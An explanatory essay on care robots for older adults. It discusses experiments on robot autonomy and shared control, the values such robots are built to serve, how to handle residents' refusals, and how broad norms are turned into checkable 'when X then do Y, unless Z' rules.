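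A home also risks comparing the robot with an ideal carer. An exhausted carer with four more residents to get out of bed may build very little trust during a lift. The paper acknowledges, citing Amanda Sharkey, that robots avoid the rudeness that comes from tiredness and overwork. A home should compare the robot with the help its residents actually receive, but it should not treat the poor quality of that help as a reason not to improve it.

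### Experiments with older adults

In a video study by Marcel Heerink, older people preferred a robot that adapted by itself, but they still wanted control over it. Watching a video is very different from living with a robot, and experiments with real robots have produced more complicated results.

*Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots* (Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 14 people aged 62 to 82 laid a table with a robot arm at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. For half of them, the robot set out a plate, cup, fork and knife by itself, and the person could only start or stop it. For the others, it asked on a screen which item to bring next and waited for an answer.

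Sessions lasted about 239 seconds on average when the robot asked, compared with 159 when it worked by itself. People were active for 31 seconds instead of less than two, and they moved closer to the robot. The researchers consider the extra time a good result because the aim with older people is to keep them involved, and most participants seemed to enjoy themselves.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The robot would not continue without an answer, so the experiment's design made people more active, and tapping a screen gives the arms little exercise. The researchers also count looking at the robot as engagement. People looked at it for longer when it asked (176 seconds, against 136 when it worked alone), but those sessions were also longer. They spent a smaller share of the session looking at the robot when it asked, 73% against 86%.

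The experiment also varied how much the robot explained. In one condition, the screen showed only what the robot was doing, such as bringing a plate. In the other, it also showed why, such as because the person had asked for it. Two published abstracts of the study contradict each other about the result. According to one, people who had to direct the robot took part more when it gave less information, while the other reports the opposite.

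The full text doesn't resolve this. It reports that autonomy and information together affected how active people were, but it doesn't give the averages for the four combinations. There are also two versions of the discussion. People seemed to want more information when the robot worked by itself, according to Olatunji and colleagues' version, but when they were directing it, according to the version reprinted in Gutman's thesis. Gutman recommends giving less information to avoid clutter and confusion, but this study is a poor basis for any rule. A home could learn more by trying both more and less information with its own residents.

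Gutman then tested table clearing with people aged 70 to 86. The thesis gives the number of participants as 21 in some places and 22 in others. Everyone tried three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the person told the robot which item to remove. At the middle level, ask-first mode, the robot suggested each item. At the highest, the robot cleared the whole table once the person started it, and the person could press stop.

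Eleven people preferred the highest level of autonomy, seven the middle and four the lowest. But they were nearly as happy with the lower levels, as 18 gave the highest level the top score for satisfaction, 17 the middle and 15 the lowest. The order in which people tried the levels affected both their satisfaction and their final preference.

Most people who went from the lowest level of robot autonomy to the highest felt that the robot had taken control away from them. One asked, "Why is he not listening to me this time?" A care home that starts with the robot asking first and later lets it act alone may get the same reaction, even from residents who would have accepted the more autonomous robot on the first day. The home should explain the change beforehand and let residents refuse it.

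How the robot announces its actions matters more when nobody is directing it. Gutman compared messages on a screen, green lights on the arm and a recorded voice. At the highest level of autonomy, the type of feedback made the most difference to how much people gestured to the robot, and the voice stood out. In *Feedback modalities for a table setting robot assistant for elder care*, Markfeld, Olatunji and colleagues (2021) also found that people preferred speech and became more involved with it, and that combining speech with lights improved their understanding. The combination is a sensible choice for Mrs Hale, who could see a light even without her hearing aid.

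These studies are limited as evidence about care homes because the participants were healthy, had no physical disability and travelled to the laboratory by themselves. They could have cleared the table without the robot, so they gave up little independence by letting it do the chore. Someone who can no longer clear a table might be more willing to let the robot do it, or less willing.

Staff will have their own reasons for wanting the robot to act alone. The pandemic prevented Gutman from recruiting older adults for a third experiment, so 80 students stood in for caregivers and assembled coloured cubes that a small robot arm brought them. Those who had to solve a puzzle at the same time preferred the robot to choose the cubes itself. A busy care worker might give the robot more autonomy for the same reason, regardless of what the resident wants.

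### Blending a person's commands with the robot's

The levels discussed so far assign each decision to a person or to the robot. In shared control, both steer at once, and software combines their commands into one movement. A common formula is

output = α·robot + (1 − α)·user,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the person steers alone, and at 1 the robot's command replaces theirs.

Suppose the home buys a robot with a handle that residents can steer by. Mrs Hale pushes straight ahead, while the robot tries to turn about 53 degrees left, towards the therapy room. Each direction can be written as a pair of numbers, for movement forwards and to the left. Hers is (1, 0) and the robot's is (0.6, 0.8). With α at 0.5, the output is

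0.5·(0.6, 0.8) + 0.5·(1, 0) = (0.8, 0.4).

This points about 27 degrees to the left, halfway between the two. They would turn about 13 degrees with α at 0.25 and about 41 degrees with α at 0.75.

The formula can also affect speed. The blended command has length 0.89 instead of 1, so a robot that used it directly would slow down whenever its direction differed from the person's. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, avoid this by blending only the direction and letting the person's joystick set the speed. If Mrs Hale's robot did the same and she pushed at half a metre per second, after two seconds she and the robot would be about 0.9 metres further forward and 0.45 metres to the left.

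Sometimes the average is worse than either command. If a linen trolley is straight ahead, Mrs Hale might steer right to get around it, (0.8, −0.6), while the robot steers left, (0.8, 0.6). An equal blend gives (0.8, 0), which takes them into the trolley. The safety layer has to check the blended command, because checking the robot's own plan would not reveal the problem.

Somebody also has to choose α. Many systems raise it as the software's estimate of where the person is trying to go becomes more certain. Collier and colleagues point out that such systems don't account for how much help the person wants. In their experiment, people could set α themselves with a dial.

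The researchers studied sense of agency, a person's feeling of controlling their actions and what follows from them. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The researchers changed α without telling participants its value, then asked them how far they agreed with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". As α increased, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control, even though they could always stop the arm by letting go of the joystick.

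Longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (correlation 0.52). This leaves most of the variation unexplained, and in some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible while the person still felt at least moderately in control. The trade-off was also partly built into the setup, because the robot knew which object the person was meant to reach and always headed straight for it, so more help was bound to shorten the path. A robot that has to guess whether Mrs Hale wants the therapy room or the window might do worse with a high α.

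Collier and colleagues also suggest that a robot could estimate loss of agency while it is moving by measuring the angle between what the person commanded and what the robot did. In the example with Mrs Hale, that angle is 27 degrees. Larger angles tended to go with lower agency scores. Participants could generally tell two settings apart once α differed by 0.2. The angle is easy to compute, but it measures only the mismatch in movement. Mrs Hale might happily accept a 27-degree turn if she knew the robot was avoiding a wet floor.

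When participants had the dial, they left α at or near 0.5 in more than half of the trials. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials participants did not adjust it during the movement, so this may show only that people tend to accept the default. A manufacturer's default is likely to matter a lot, especially to residents who find a dial difficult to use.

Most of these participants were 30 or younger, and about two of the 24 were over 65. Studies of people with disabilities also find that better performance does not guarantee satisfaction. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot either manually or with full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

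*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of another form of shared control with 24 wheelchair users aged 19 to 68 at a trade fair in Düsseldorf. The robot arm suggested likely directions of movement through smart glasses, and the person chose one, so the system did not average two commands. Everyone managed to move an object from a shelf to a basket. When participants rated how much automation they would like, from none to complete, more people chose the midpoint than any other value, and nobody chose the highest levels. They wanted to stay independent of technical devices, although they agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential.

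They had just used a system near the middle of that scale, which may have influenced their answers. Learning it was also tiring, and some felt mentally overstrained. People who already used a robot arm with an ordinary joystick found it hard to switch, and several participants wanted to be able to ignore the suggestions and steer manually. Older residents might need more practice than an hour at a trade fair allows, and shared control that demands constant attention could suit them less well than a robot that does the task on its own.

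### Who programmed the robot

A person can lose control to another person as well as to a machine. In a survey by Yang and colleagues, 21 people read descriptions of four versions of the one-armed robot Stretch and rated, from 1 to 5, how much agency they would feel with each. The manufacturer had programmed the first version to act by itself. The second learned from the user's demonstrations and then acted by itself. A professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth.

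The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings. The baseline, a robot that the user operates, scored 3.365. Autonomous action lowered the score by 0.865, and a third party's involvement lowered it by 1.996. When both applied, the total drop was 0.980 smaller than the sum of the two, because the effects overlap.

| Robot | Change from baseline | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| The user operates it | 0 | 3.365 |
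| The user programs it, and it acts by itself | −0.865 | 2.500 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it acts by itself | −0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 = −1.881 | 1.484 |
| A professional operates it remotely | −1.996 | 1.369 |

Ratings differed only slightly, and not significantly, between the robot a third party had programmed in advance and the one a third party steered live. People felt much more in control when they taught the robot themselves, even though it then acted alone. Trust in the third party added 1.250 to the rating, which would bring the remotely operated robot to about 2.6, roughly level with the one the user programs.

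Preferences also depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly favoured the two autonomous robots. For playing a board game with an ill mother or feeding the dog, the most common first choice was to operate the robot themselves. This was the overwhelming first choice for fetching medication after surgery or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, and people ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last for those tasks. This supports setting the robot's level of autonomy according to the possible harm. People also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

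These 21 participants, 18 of them women, were all between 18 and 34, and none used the robots they rated. In several scenarios, they imagined being away from home while the robot looked after something or someone else, which is closer to a relative's situation than a resident's. Some gave lower ratings to the robot they would operate themselves because they doubted they could control it. That doubt could be much stronger in someone with a tremor or poor eyesight. The study also can't show whether people with memory problems would feel in control of a robot they had taught a month earlier but no longer remembered teaching.

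The word "user" is also ambiguous in a care home. If a care worker teaches the robot how to escort Mrs Hale, the care worker has programmed it, and may be a third party to Mrs Hale, like the manufacturer. Mrs Hale may trust the care worker more than a distant company, and the survey suggests that trust helps, but it did not test this case. A home that wants residents to benefit from programming the robot should let them do some of the teaching, for instance by showing the robot where to wait.

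### Weighing more autonomy against less

The case for more autonomy is strongest where controlling the robot is a burden. Full autonomy saved the people with spinal cord injuries effort, and some residents will never be able to use a joystick, however much they practise. A robot that doesn't need a carer to operate it can also give people time alone, which people with physical disabilities strongly want, according to Goldau and colleagues. Automation does not always weaken the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite experiments in which people took credit for improvements that came from automatic help, even when they knew about it.

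However, people in several of these studies gave up speed or ease to keep control. Yang and colleagues also cite research linking a greater sense of control with better physical health and psychological well-being in older adults. That research concerns life in general, not robots, and the link could run in both directions, since healthier people have more control over their lives. It is still a good reason to measure whether residents feel in control as well as whether they arrive on time.

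Robot autonomy and human control may be compatible if people can feel in control without steering the robot. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) proposes "implicit control", in which a robot acts autonomously but adjusts to a person's natural behaviour. The paper examines user comments on two feeding robots.

WAFFLE uses glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone to detect chewing and talking. The robot waits while the person is busy and offers the next bite when they seem ready. CRAFTT uses a camera to read facial expressions, head movements and gaze, and changes how fast and how close the spoon approaches.

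In 11 of 15 relevant comments on WAFFLE, and 13 of 15 on CRAFTT, people described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to them. One WAFFLE user with a motor impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal". People also found WAFFLE less work than opening their mouths to request each bite, and it let them carry on a conversation. Both are advantages over ask-first mode for a task that needs the same small decision every half minute.

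The evidence is early, and only two of the 43 participants in the two studies had motor impairments. The counts cover comments that touched on each theme, not all participants, and one researcher per study sorted them. Some of the researchers had also helped build the robots. WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that a person was still chewing, so people had to keep watching it. Some also felt they had to sit unnaturally still. A few preferred opening their mouths because it gave them a definite way to control the robot, and some CRAFTT users preferred the non-adaptive version because it was more consistent.

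The harder problem is that people can feel in control of a robot when they are not. One CRAFTT user felt able to stop the robot by reacting to it, without fully knowing how. That confidence is misplaced if the camera misreads the user's face. Parkinson's disease, for example, can make a face less expressive, so a robot that relies on expressions might keep approaching a frightened resident who had believed she could stop it.

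Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit control where the cues are natural and the robot can read them reliably, and they suggest combining it with explicit controls such as a safety override. By that standard, implicit control is suitable for setting the pace of the walk to therapy, since the robot can slow down when Mrs Hale does, without a command. At the bedroom door it is unsuitable because the robot cannot tell what her silence means.

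## Choosing the values the robot is built to serve

A robot can ask before every action and still serve the wrong purpose. Somebody chooses that purpose for every care robot, often without noticing. If the supplier built the robot to fill therapy sessions, it will treat Mrs Hale's "not today" as an obstacle, but if the supplier built it to help her spend the day as she likes, it will treat the same words as an instruction.

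### Values that nobody writes down

Choosing a robot's task expresses a value. A home that buys a robot to take people to therapy but not to the garden has given therapy priority, at least for now. Default settings express values too. Dori, a Korean robot in the shape of a teddy bear, reminds frail older people living at home to take their medicine. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, set it to stop after three prompts and then send a record to the family and medical staff. These settings determine how long the robot keeps prompting someone who has said no, and who learns of the refusal.

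In a robot that learns, the reward can matter more than any setting. With the reminders, for example, the best style depended on how heavily the reward weighed one annoyed resident against one attended session. Training data also brings in values. If the care workers who show the robot how to escort people are always in a hurry, it will learn to hurry, even though nobody has decided that speed matters more than company.

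The data a robot records can later shape its purpose. Suppose the home's robot logs arrival times and refusals but not whether anyone enjoyed the walk. After six months the manager has a graph of attendance but no record of enjoyment, so when the supplier asks her what to improve, she will probably say attendance.

A buyer can learn much about the values a robot is built to serve by asking what counts as success for the robot and what it does after a refusal, though judging the answers is harder than getting them.

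### Autonomy above five other values

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed six values for companion robots in older people's own homes. Autonomy is choosing one's own goals and how to pursue them. Independence is being able to act on those choices without anyone's permission or help, and enablement is having the means to do so. The others are safety, privacy and social connectedness. A person receiving care can have autonomy without independence, as when a woman who needs help to dress still decides what to wear.

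Sorell and Draper rank autonomy above the other five values, as Vivienne Jia Zhong and Theresa Schmiedel note in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* Their argument starts from how people treat younger adults. If a man of 45 with a bad back skips his exercises, nobody thinks his daughter may make him do them. Sorell and Draper see no reason to treat an older woman differently if she is frail but thinks clearly. She may reasonably prefer a week of bruises to a day in a chair, so she should be able to switch off a robot's reminders to use her walking frame. But they think a robot should not obey a request to drop someone from a balcony, because it cannot tell whether the person is competent to make that decision.

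Focus groups of older people, relatives and paid carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK mostly supported this ranking, except in some cases where safety was at risk. Participants also tended to look for a compromise before asking which value should take priority. For example, someone who resents being told to exercise at six might agree to half past six, after her television programme.

Sorell and Draper rank the values within the life of one mentally able person who has one robot. Their ranking does not settle whose autonomy counts when 40 people in a care home share a robot.

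### Starting from the practice of care

Another approach begins with what carers do. In value-sensitive design, designers consider human values throughout the design of a computer system. Critics object that this method gives no ethical grounds for choosing some values over others. Van Wynsberghe (2016) answers them with care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities.

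Her version, care-centred value-sensitive design, uses four values that correspond to stages of care described by the care ethicist Joan Tronto. Attentiveness means noticing that someone needs something, and responsibility means taking on the job of meeting that need. Competence means doing the job well. Reciprocity concerns the response of the person receiving care, which shows whether the care has worked.

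An ethicist and a roboticist collect information about the care practice, analyse how these values appear in it, compare scenarios and then recommend a design. They may repeat these steps several times. Early in development they can still change the robot's whole interface or level of autonomy, but if they start when it is nearly finished, they may be able to make only small changes.

Applying this method to the walk to therapy would reveal things that a list of values could miss. A nurse who notices a limp on the walk also has to take responsibility for reporting it, steady Mrs Hale's arm and see from her face whether that helped. If a robot takes over the walk, the design team has to decide who will do each of these things. The robot might detect that Mrs Hale is walking more slowly, but if it sends the alert to an inbox that nobody checks, nobody has taken responsibility.

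Van Wynsberghe presents the method as a starting point. It does not settle conflicts between values, and people must still weigh consequences and duties after using it. She also limits it to robots that help meet a need through interaction between caregiver and care receiver. It would cover a robot that accompanies someone on the walk to therapy, but probably not one that disinfects empty rooms at night.

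### Deriving a principle from verdicts on cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have tried to make the weighing explicit. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives a principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. The Andersons expect ethicists to agree on many such cases, and think people will agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

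This example uses invented scores to show how the method could work. A resident refuses a pill, and the robot can either accept the refusal or call a nurse. An ethicist scores each action on two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy, using positive numbers if the action fulfils the duty and negative numbers if it violates it.

For autonomy, accepting the refusal scores 1 and calling a nurse scores −1. For preventing harm, calling a nurse scores 0, and accepting the refusal scores 0, −1 or −2, depending on whether missing the tablet does no harm, slight harm or serious harm. The program uses only the differences, subtracting the rejected action's score from the preferred action's score.

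| Effect of missing the tablet | Ethicists' verdict | Difference in preventing harm | Difference in respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept the refusal | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Serious harm | Call a nurse | 0 − (−2) = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The program starts with a principle so loose that it supports either action in every case. It then raises the minimum differences until the principle supports all of the verdicts and none of their opposites. One principle that fits these two cases ranks one action above another if

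harm difference ≥ 1, or (harm difference ≥ −1 and autonomy difference ≥ −1).

Now suppose that missing the tablet does slight harm. Calling a nurse ranks above accepting the refusal because it is 1 better on harm. But accepting the refusal also ranks above calling a nurse, because it is better on autonomy and only 1 worse on harm. The two options tie, so the ethicists have to decide this case too. If they accept the refusal, the program changes the principle so that an action must be 2 better on harm, rather than 1, to rank higher on that basis alone. The principle then amounts to accepting a refusal unless serious harm would follow.

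The program also detects contradictions. If ethicists accept one resident's refusal and overrule another's when the two cases have identical scores, they have either made a mistake or left something out, such as whether each resident understood the risk. Staff who argue about such cases might find this check more useful than the principle itself.

Anderson and Anderson built a principle of this kind into a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot. A person entered when a medicine was due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, so the reasons for acting grew stronger as time passed. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applied the method to a simulated and a real elder care robot.

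In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) tested the principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients' treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's, and the majority agreed with the system on every question.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 instances, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases the program had used to derive its principles. The program builds each principle to fit those cases, so agreement on them shows that outside ethicists mostly share the project's verdicts. Only the remaining 40% test how well the principles extend to new cases.

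The test does show that a few short principles can reproduce most of the verdicts of a small group of ethicists, in a form that other people can inspect and dispute. But ethicists who agree can still be wrong, and residents might reject their verdicts. To apply such a principle, a robot would also have to distinguish slight harm from serious harm, which the test did not examine. Anderson and Anderson expect more agreement if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That may be true, but in practice a robot would have to identify those features itself.

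The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and Anderson think autonomous systems are less likely to operate in this sensitive area, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. But a mild version of this question arises for the home's robot every time Mrs Hale says no to therapy.

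Other researchers doubt that a single principle is the right goal. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues note that there is no agreement on which moral theory is correct, so they draw their cases from several ethical frameworks.

### Asking the people in the home

For their test, the Andersons asked ethicists rather than residents. Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed 23 people at a nursing home in Switzerland (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a robot with nearly the same job as the imaginary one. Participants received 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and chose the three most important for each of the robot's tasks, such as finding a resident or walking with them.

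In the interviews and group discussions, people mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. They mentioned autonomy much less, but the number of mentions is a poor guide to its importance. Autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, whereas safety was a concern throughout the walk because someone could fall at any point.

When people did discuss refusal, every group agreed that the resident's autonomy outranks care, which here means trying to get them to therapy for their own good. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to first encourage a resident who refuses. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide". A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could tell whether a little more persuasion would help.

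There was less agreement about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. Caregivers worried that some residents cannot judge the danger and might have an accident, or that staff might not be able to find them afterwards. "In this case, safety comes first", one caregiver said.

Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept their decision and then notify staff, who can intervene if necessary. This is sensible, but it does not fully put autonomy first, because staff can still overrule the resident. The robot would also report the decision without asking the resident, although Zhong and Schmiedel want it to ask for consent before telling staff that someone feels unwell.

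The robot can also affect people who never use it. All three relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the resident's family. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot talk about current events, discuss personal topics only if the resident raises them first, and change the subject if the conversation becomes sensitive.

Five residents of one home are too few to represent older people in general, and the participants were judging a robot they had not lived with. The cards may also have influenced their answers, although eight further values emerged from what they said. The results also depend on who is asked. In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel cite, experts from the care-service and robot industries ranked technological innovation and benefits to labour and health highest, and autonomy lower.

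### Two dilemmas in the home

Before they settled on Dori's three prompts, Kim and colleagues asked 22 caregivers and 25 nurses and other medical staff about two dilemmas. In one, Mr A has nearly fallen twice, so he leaves the bathroom door open and lets the robot monitor him, but he does not want it monitoring him while he undresses. In the other, Mr K does not want to take his lunchtime medicine because it makes him too sleepy, but the robot hovers around him and keeps telling him to take it.

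| Question, rated from 1 to 7 | Caregivers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot stop filming as soon as the person asks? (7 = stop immediately) | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Does detecting falls matter more than dignity or privacy? (7 = detecting falls matters more) | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Should it stop prompting as soon as someone refuses medicine? (7 = strongly agree) | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| Should it stop after about three prompts? (7 = strongly agree) | 4.82 | 4.80 |

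The groups clearly differed about the bathroom. Medical staff leaned towards stopping the camera at once, while caregivers leaned slightly towards continuing to film the man against his wishes. The caregivers' average was 3.82, close to the midpoint of 4, so they had no strong preference as a group. Kim and colleagues suggest that caregivers see observation as part of their job. The two groups gave almost identical answers about medicine.

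The bathroom may be the harder case because it is more intimate. In a survey cited by the German Ethics Council, three-quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink, but approval fell as the tasks became more intimate.

No older people answered these questions. The researchers assumed that older people and their families would have the same goals. They based the robot's programming on the caregivers' judgments because the robot takes over part of the caregivers' role. Another team could have used the medical staff's judgments or asked Mr A.

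For the bathroom, they proposed tracking the positions of a person's joints without storing pictures. No one could look at footage later, but the camera would still be on, and Mr A did not want the robot to monitor him at all while he undressed. Three prompts and a report might not help Mr K much either. If the medicine is making him too sleepy, he may need a different dose or drug, so the report should say why he refuses it.

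### Learning each resident's own priorities

Since people disagree so much, giving every resident's robot the same values may be a mistake. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn proposes that a care system learn each person's moral priorities and act on them. One woman might want the robot to call her daughter whenever she hasn't moved for an unusually long time. Another might rather risk lying on the floor for an hour than have her daughter constantly check on her. A system that learned these preferences could respect both, without imposing someone else's ranking of privacy and safety.

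It is hard to learn people's priorities from what they do. In Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews, one resident who preferred to return alone was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. A robot that counted refusals would treat them alike and might infer that both valued independence more than safety. The robot might do better to tell the resident who worried about being a burden that walking back together is no trouble.

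A robot that learns from residents' behaviour can also reinforce their low expectations. A resident who has spent years trying not to bother the nurses may turn down help she would like. The robot would then learn to offer less, giving her fewer chances to accept. Asking residents directly about their priorities avoids some of this, but people are not always good at predicting what they will want when they are in pain or frightened.

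A person's priorities also cannot settle questions about other people's interests. Mrs Hale's son may object to the robot chatting about his divorce, even if she is happy for it to do so. If a profile puts safety so far above privacy that the robot films everyone in the corridor, the other residents have a right to object.

Misselhorn's proposal also conflicts with the Andersons' view that machines should stay out of decisions on which ethicists disagree. Learned priorities would be most useful in exactly those decisions. A defender could reply that the resident makes the decision and the robot only carries it out. This is convincing if she has stated or approved the priority, but much less so if the robot has inferred it from a dozen walks. Residents should therefore be able to see their profile in plain language and correct it, and the home should decide which choices no profile may change.

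### Danger, confusion and changing wishes

Putting autonomy first works best when a resident understands what she is refusing and risks only harm she could recover from. If Mrs Hale skips one therapy session, for example, the robot should leave her alone.

Danger makes the choice harder. If she sets off for her room alone, not knowing that the corridor is wet, the robot should warn her. This doesn't override her choice, because she made it without knowing about the floor. If she decides to go anyway, the risk depends partly on her health. Sorell and Draper accept that the same fall can be more serious at 90 than at 45, but they still want a high threshold for intervening, because a home that tried to prevent every minor injury would leave residents with very little freedom.

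The robot should also give more weight to residents' refusals than to their commands. If Mrs Hale refuses its company, it only has to go away, but if she orders it to lead her through the yard where delivery lorries reverse, obeying would help put her in danger. The home can program the robot to decline such orders without giving it the power to stop her from going there herself.

A confused resident may ask for something she might not choose with a clear mind. For example, a resident with an infection may suddenly insist that she has to go home to her mother, who died decades ago. But if the home makes an exception for confused people, someone has to decide who is confused, and the robot is poorly equipped to judge that. It could mistake Mrs Hale's failure to answer for confusion when she has left her hearing aid in her room. When in doubt, the robot should call a care worker rather than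 obey or overrule the resident. Who can consent on behalf of someone with dementia is a separate question.

Wishes also change, and respect for autonomy does not determine whether the earlier or later wish counts. In January, Mrs Hale might tell the robot to keep encouraging her to go to therapy because she is always glad afterwards, then in June tell it to leave her alone. Her January request is a good reason for the robot to remind her once of what she asked, but not for it to keep knocking at her door. If she refuses every session for two weeks, a care worker should ask her whether she still wants the encouragement and whether something is wrong with the therapy.

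A home could therefore adopt a rule narrower than "autonomy first". The robot reminds the resident of the benefits once, then accepts a refusal. Only a care worker may go further, and only if the resident does not seem to understand the decision or serious harm is likely.

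## Turning values into rules the robot must obey

A care worker could follow the instruction "Remind her of the benefits once, then accept a refusal", but a robot would also need to know which words count as a refusal, how soon to respond, and what to do if Mrs Hale says no while a smoke alarm is ringing. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues proposed a method for turning broad principles such as dignity into instructions this specific in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022). The method produces SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms in the form "when X then do Y, unless Z".

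### The parts of a rule

The usual example is a nursing-home robot that can open curtains.

| Part of the rule | In the curtain example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A resident asks the robot to open the curtains |
| Response | The robot opens them |
| Time limit | Within 30 minutes |
| First "unless" clause | If the resident is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why |
| Second "unless" clause | If the resident is also highly distressed, the robot opens them |

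The time limit comes from a shorter version of the rule in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024). A robot that keeps the resident waiting for 29 minutes still obeys it.

The shorter version tells the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes unless the resident is under-dressed. The robot could open the curtains while she is under-dressed without breaking this rule, although most people would take it to mean that they should stay closed. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) explains that "A unless B" logically means only "if not B, then A". For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open the possibility that she joins from Rome by video. To protect the resident's privacy, the rule has to state what the robot must do when the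 exception applies, as the longer version does.

### From capabilities to rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process for producing such rules and building a robot that follows them. Developers list what the robot can do, work out the rules with the people concerned, check the rules for flaws, build them into the robot, and verify that it complies. If they find a problem at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

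One example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers worked with prospective users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two uses. The robot helps someone cook a simple pasta dish, and calls for emergency support if it finds the person on the floor or there is a fire.

In the first stage, the developers list events, such as a smoke alarm going off, and measures, such as whether the user is busy. Measures are facts the robot can look up when it needs them. This list raises ethical questions. A camera that can recognise a fall can also film someone undressing. A robot that can tell when someone is unwell should have a way to fetch help, so the developers may have to add a capability they had not planned.

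In the second stage, ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users turn principles into rules. No sensor can measure autonomy, so they look for an observable proxy. For ALMI, the proxy is whether the person agrees to a call for help, which the robot determines through voice recognition. A proxy never captures the whole principle. For example, people sometimes agree just to stop a robot from asking.

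In plain words, three of ALMI's rules are:

1. At mealtime, tell the user within ten minutes, unless they are busy, in which case remind them later.
2. When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
3. When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless they do not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Calinescu and colleagues want the developers to cancel the project if the group cannot agree on a workable set of rules, or if the robot would need a capability that nobody can build or afford. They consider cancellation a good outcome in these cases, though a company that has already spent its budget may disagree.

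### Checking the rules for flaws

Each of the three rules looks sensible, but sensible rules written by a lawyer and a nurse can be impossible to follow together. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a software tool that checks rules for five kinds of flaw. The examples here are invented for the imaginary care home.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot can never follow the rule | One rule requires a spoken announcement at every bedroom door, and another forbids the robot to speak near bedrooms |
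| The rule conflicts with another in some situations | The robot must knock when therapy is due but must not knock during rest hours, and one session starts during rest hours |
| The rule is redundant | One rule bans the robot from all bathrooms, and another bans it from Mrs Hale's |
| The rules are too restrictive | The robot may not enter a corridor with a resident in it, so it cannot escort anyone |
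| The rules are insufficient | The robot may not enter a bedroom uninvited, but it may film through the open door |

To find the last two flaws, the tool needs a description of what the robot is for and what it must never do. If nobody has listed filming through doors as a concern, the tool has no basis for reporting it.

Flaws like these are common. Across nine case studies, including care robots and drones that look for tree disease, Feng and colleagues found 62 problems in 233 rules written by eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds.

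Non-specialists can struggle to repair flaws in the rules because some checking tools report a conflict as a string of event names and clock ticks. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) had a language model explain each conflict in ordinary English and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology then tried to fix four planted errors within 25 minutes, both with the language model and by hand. Each group fixed two errors by hand and all four with the language model, which took one group 12.5 minutes and the other the full 25. Both groups worked by hand second, on a different set of rules, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

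The study measured whether the conflicts disappeared but did not assess whether the repaired rules were good. Deleting a rule that protects privacy, for example, would remove any conflict with that rule.

### The smoke alarm and the fall

ALMI's second and third rules conflict. Suppose a man falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and 30 seconds later the smoke alarm goes off. The smoke rule requires the robot to make a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the fall rule forbids any call until after that deadline.

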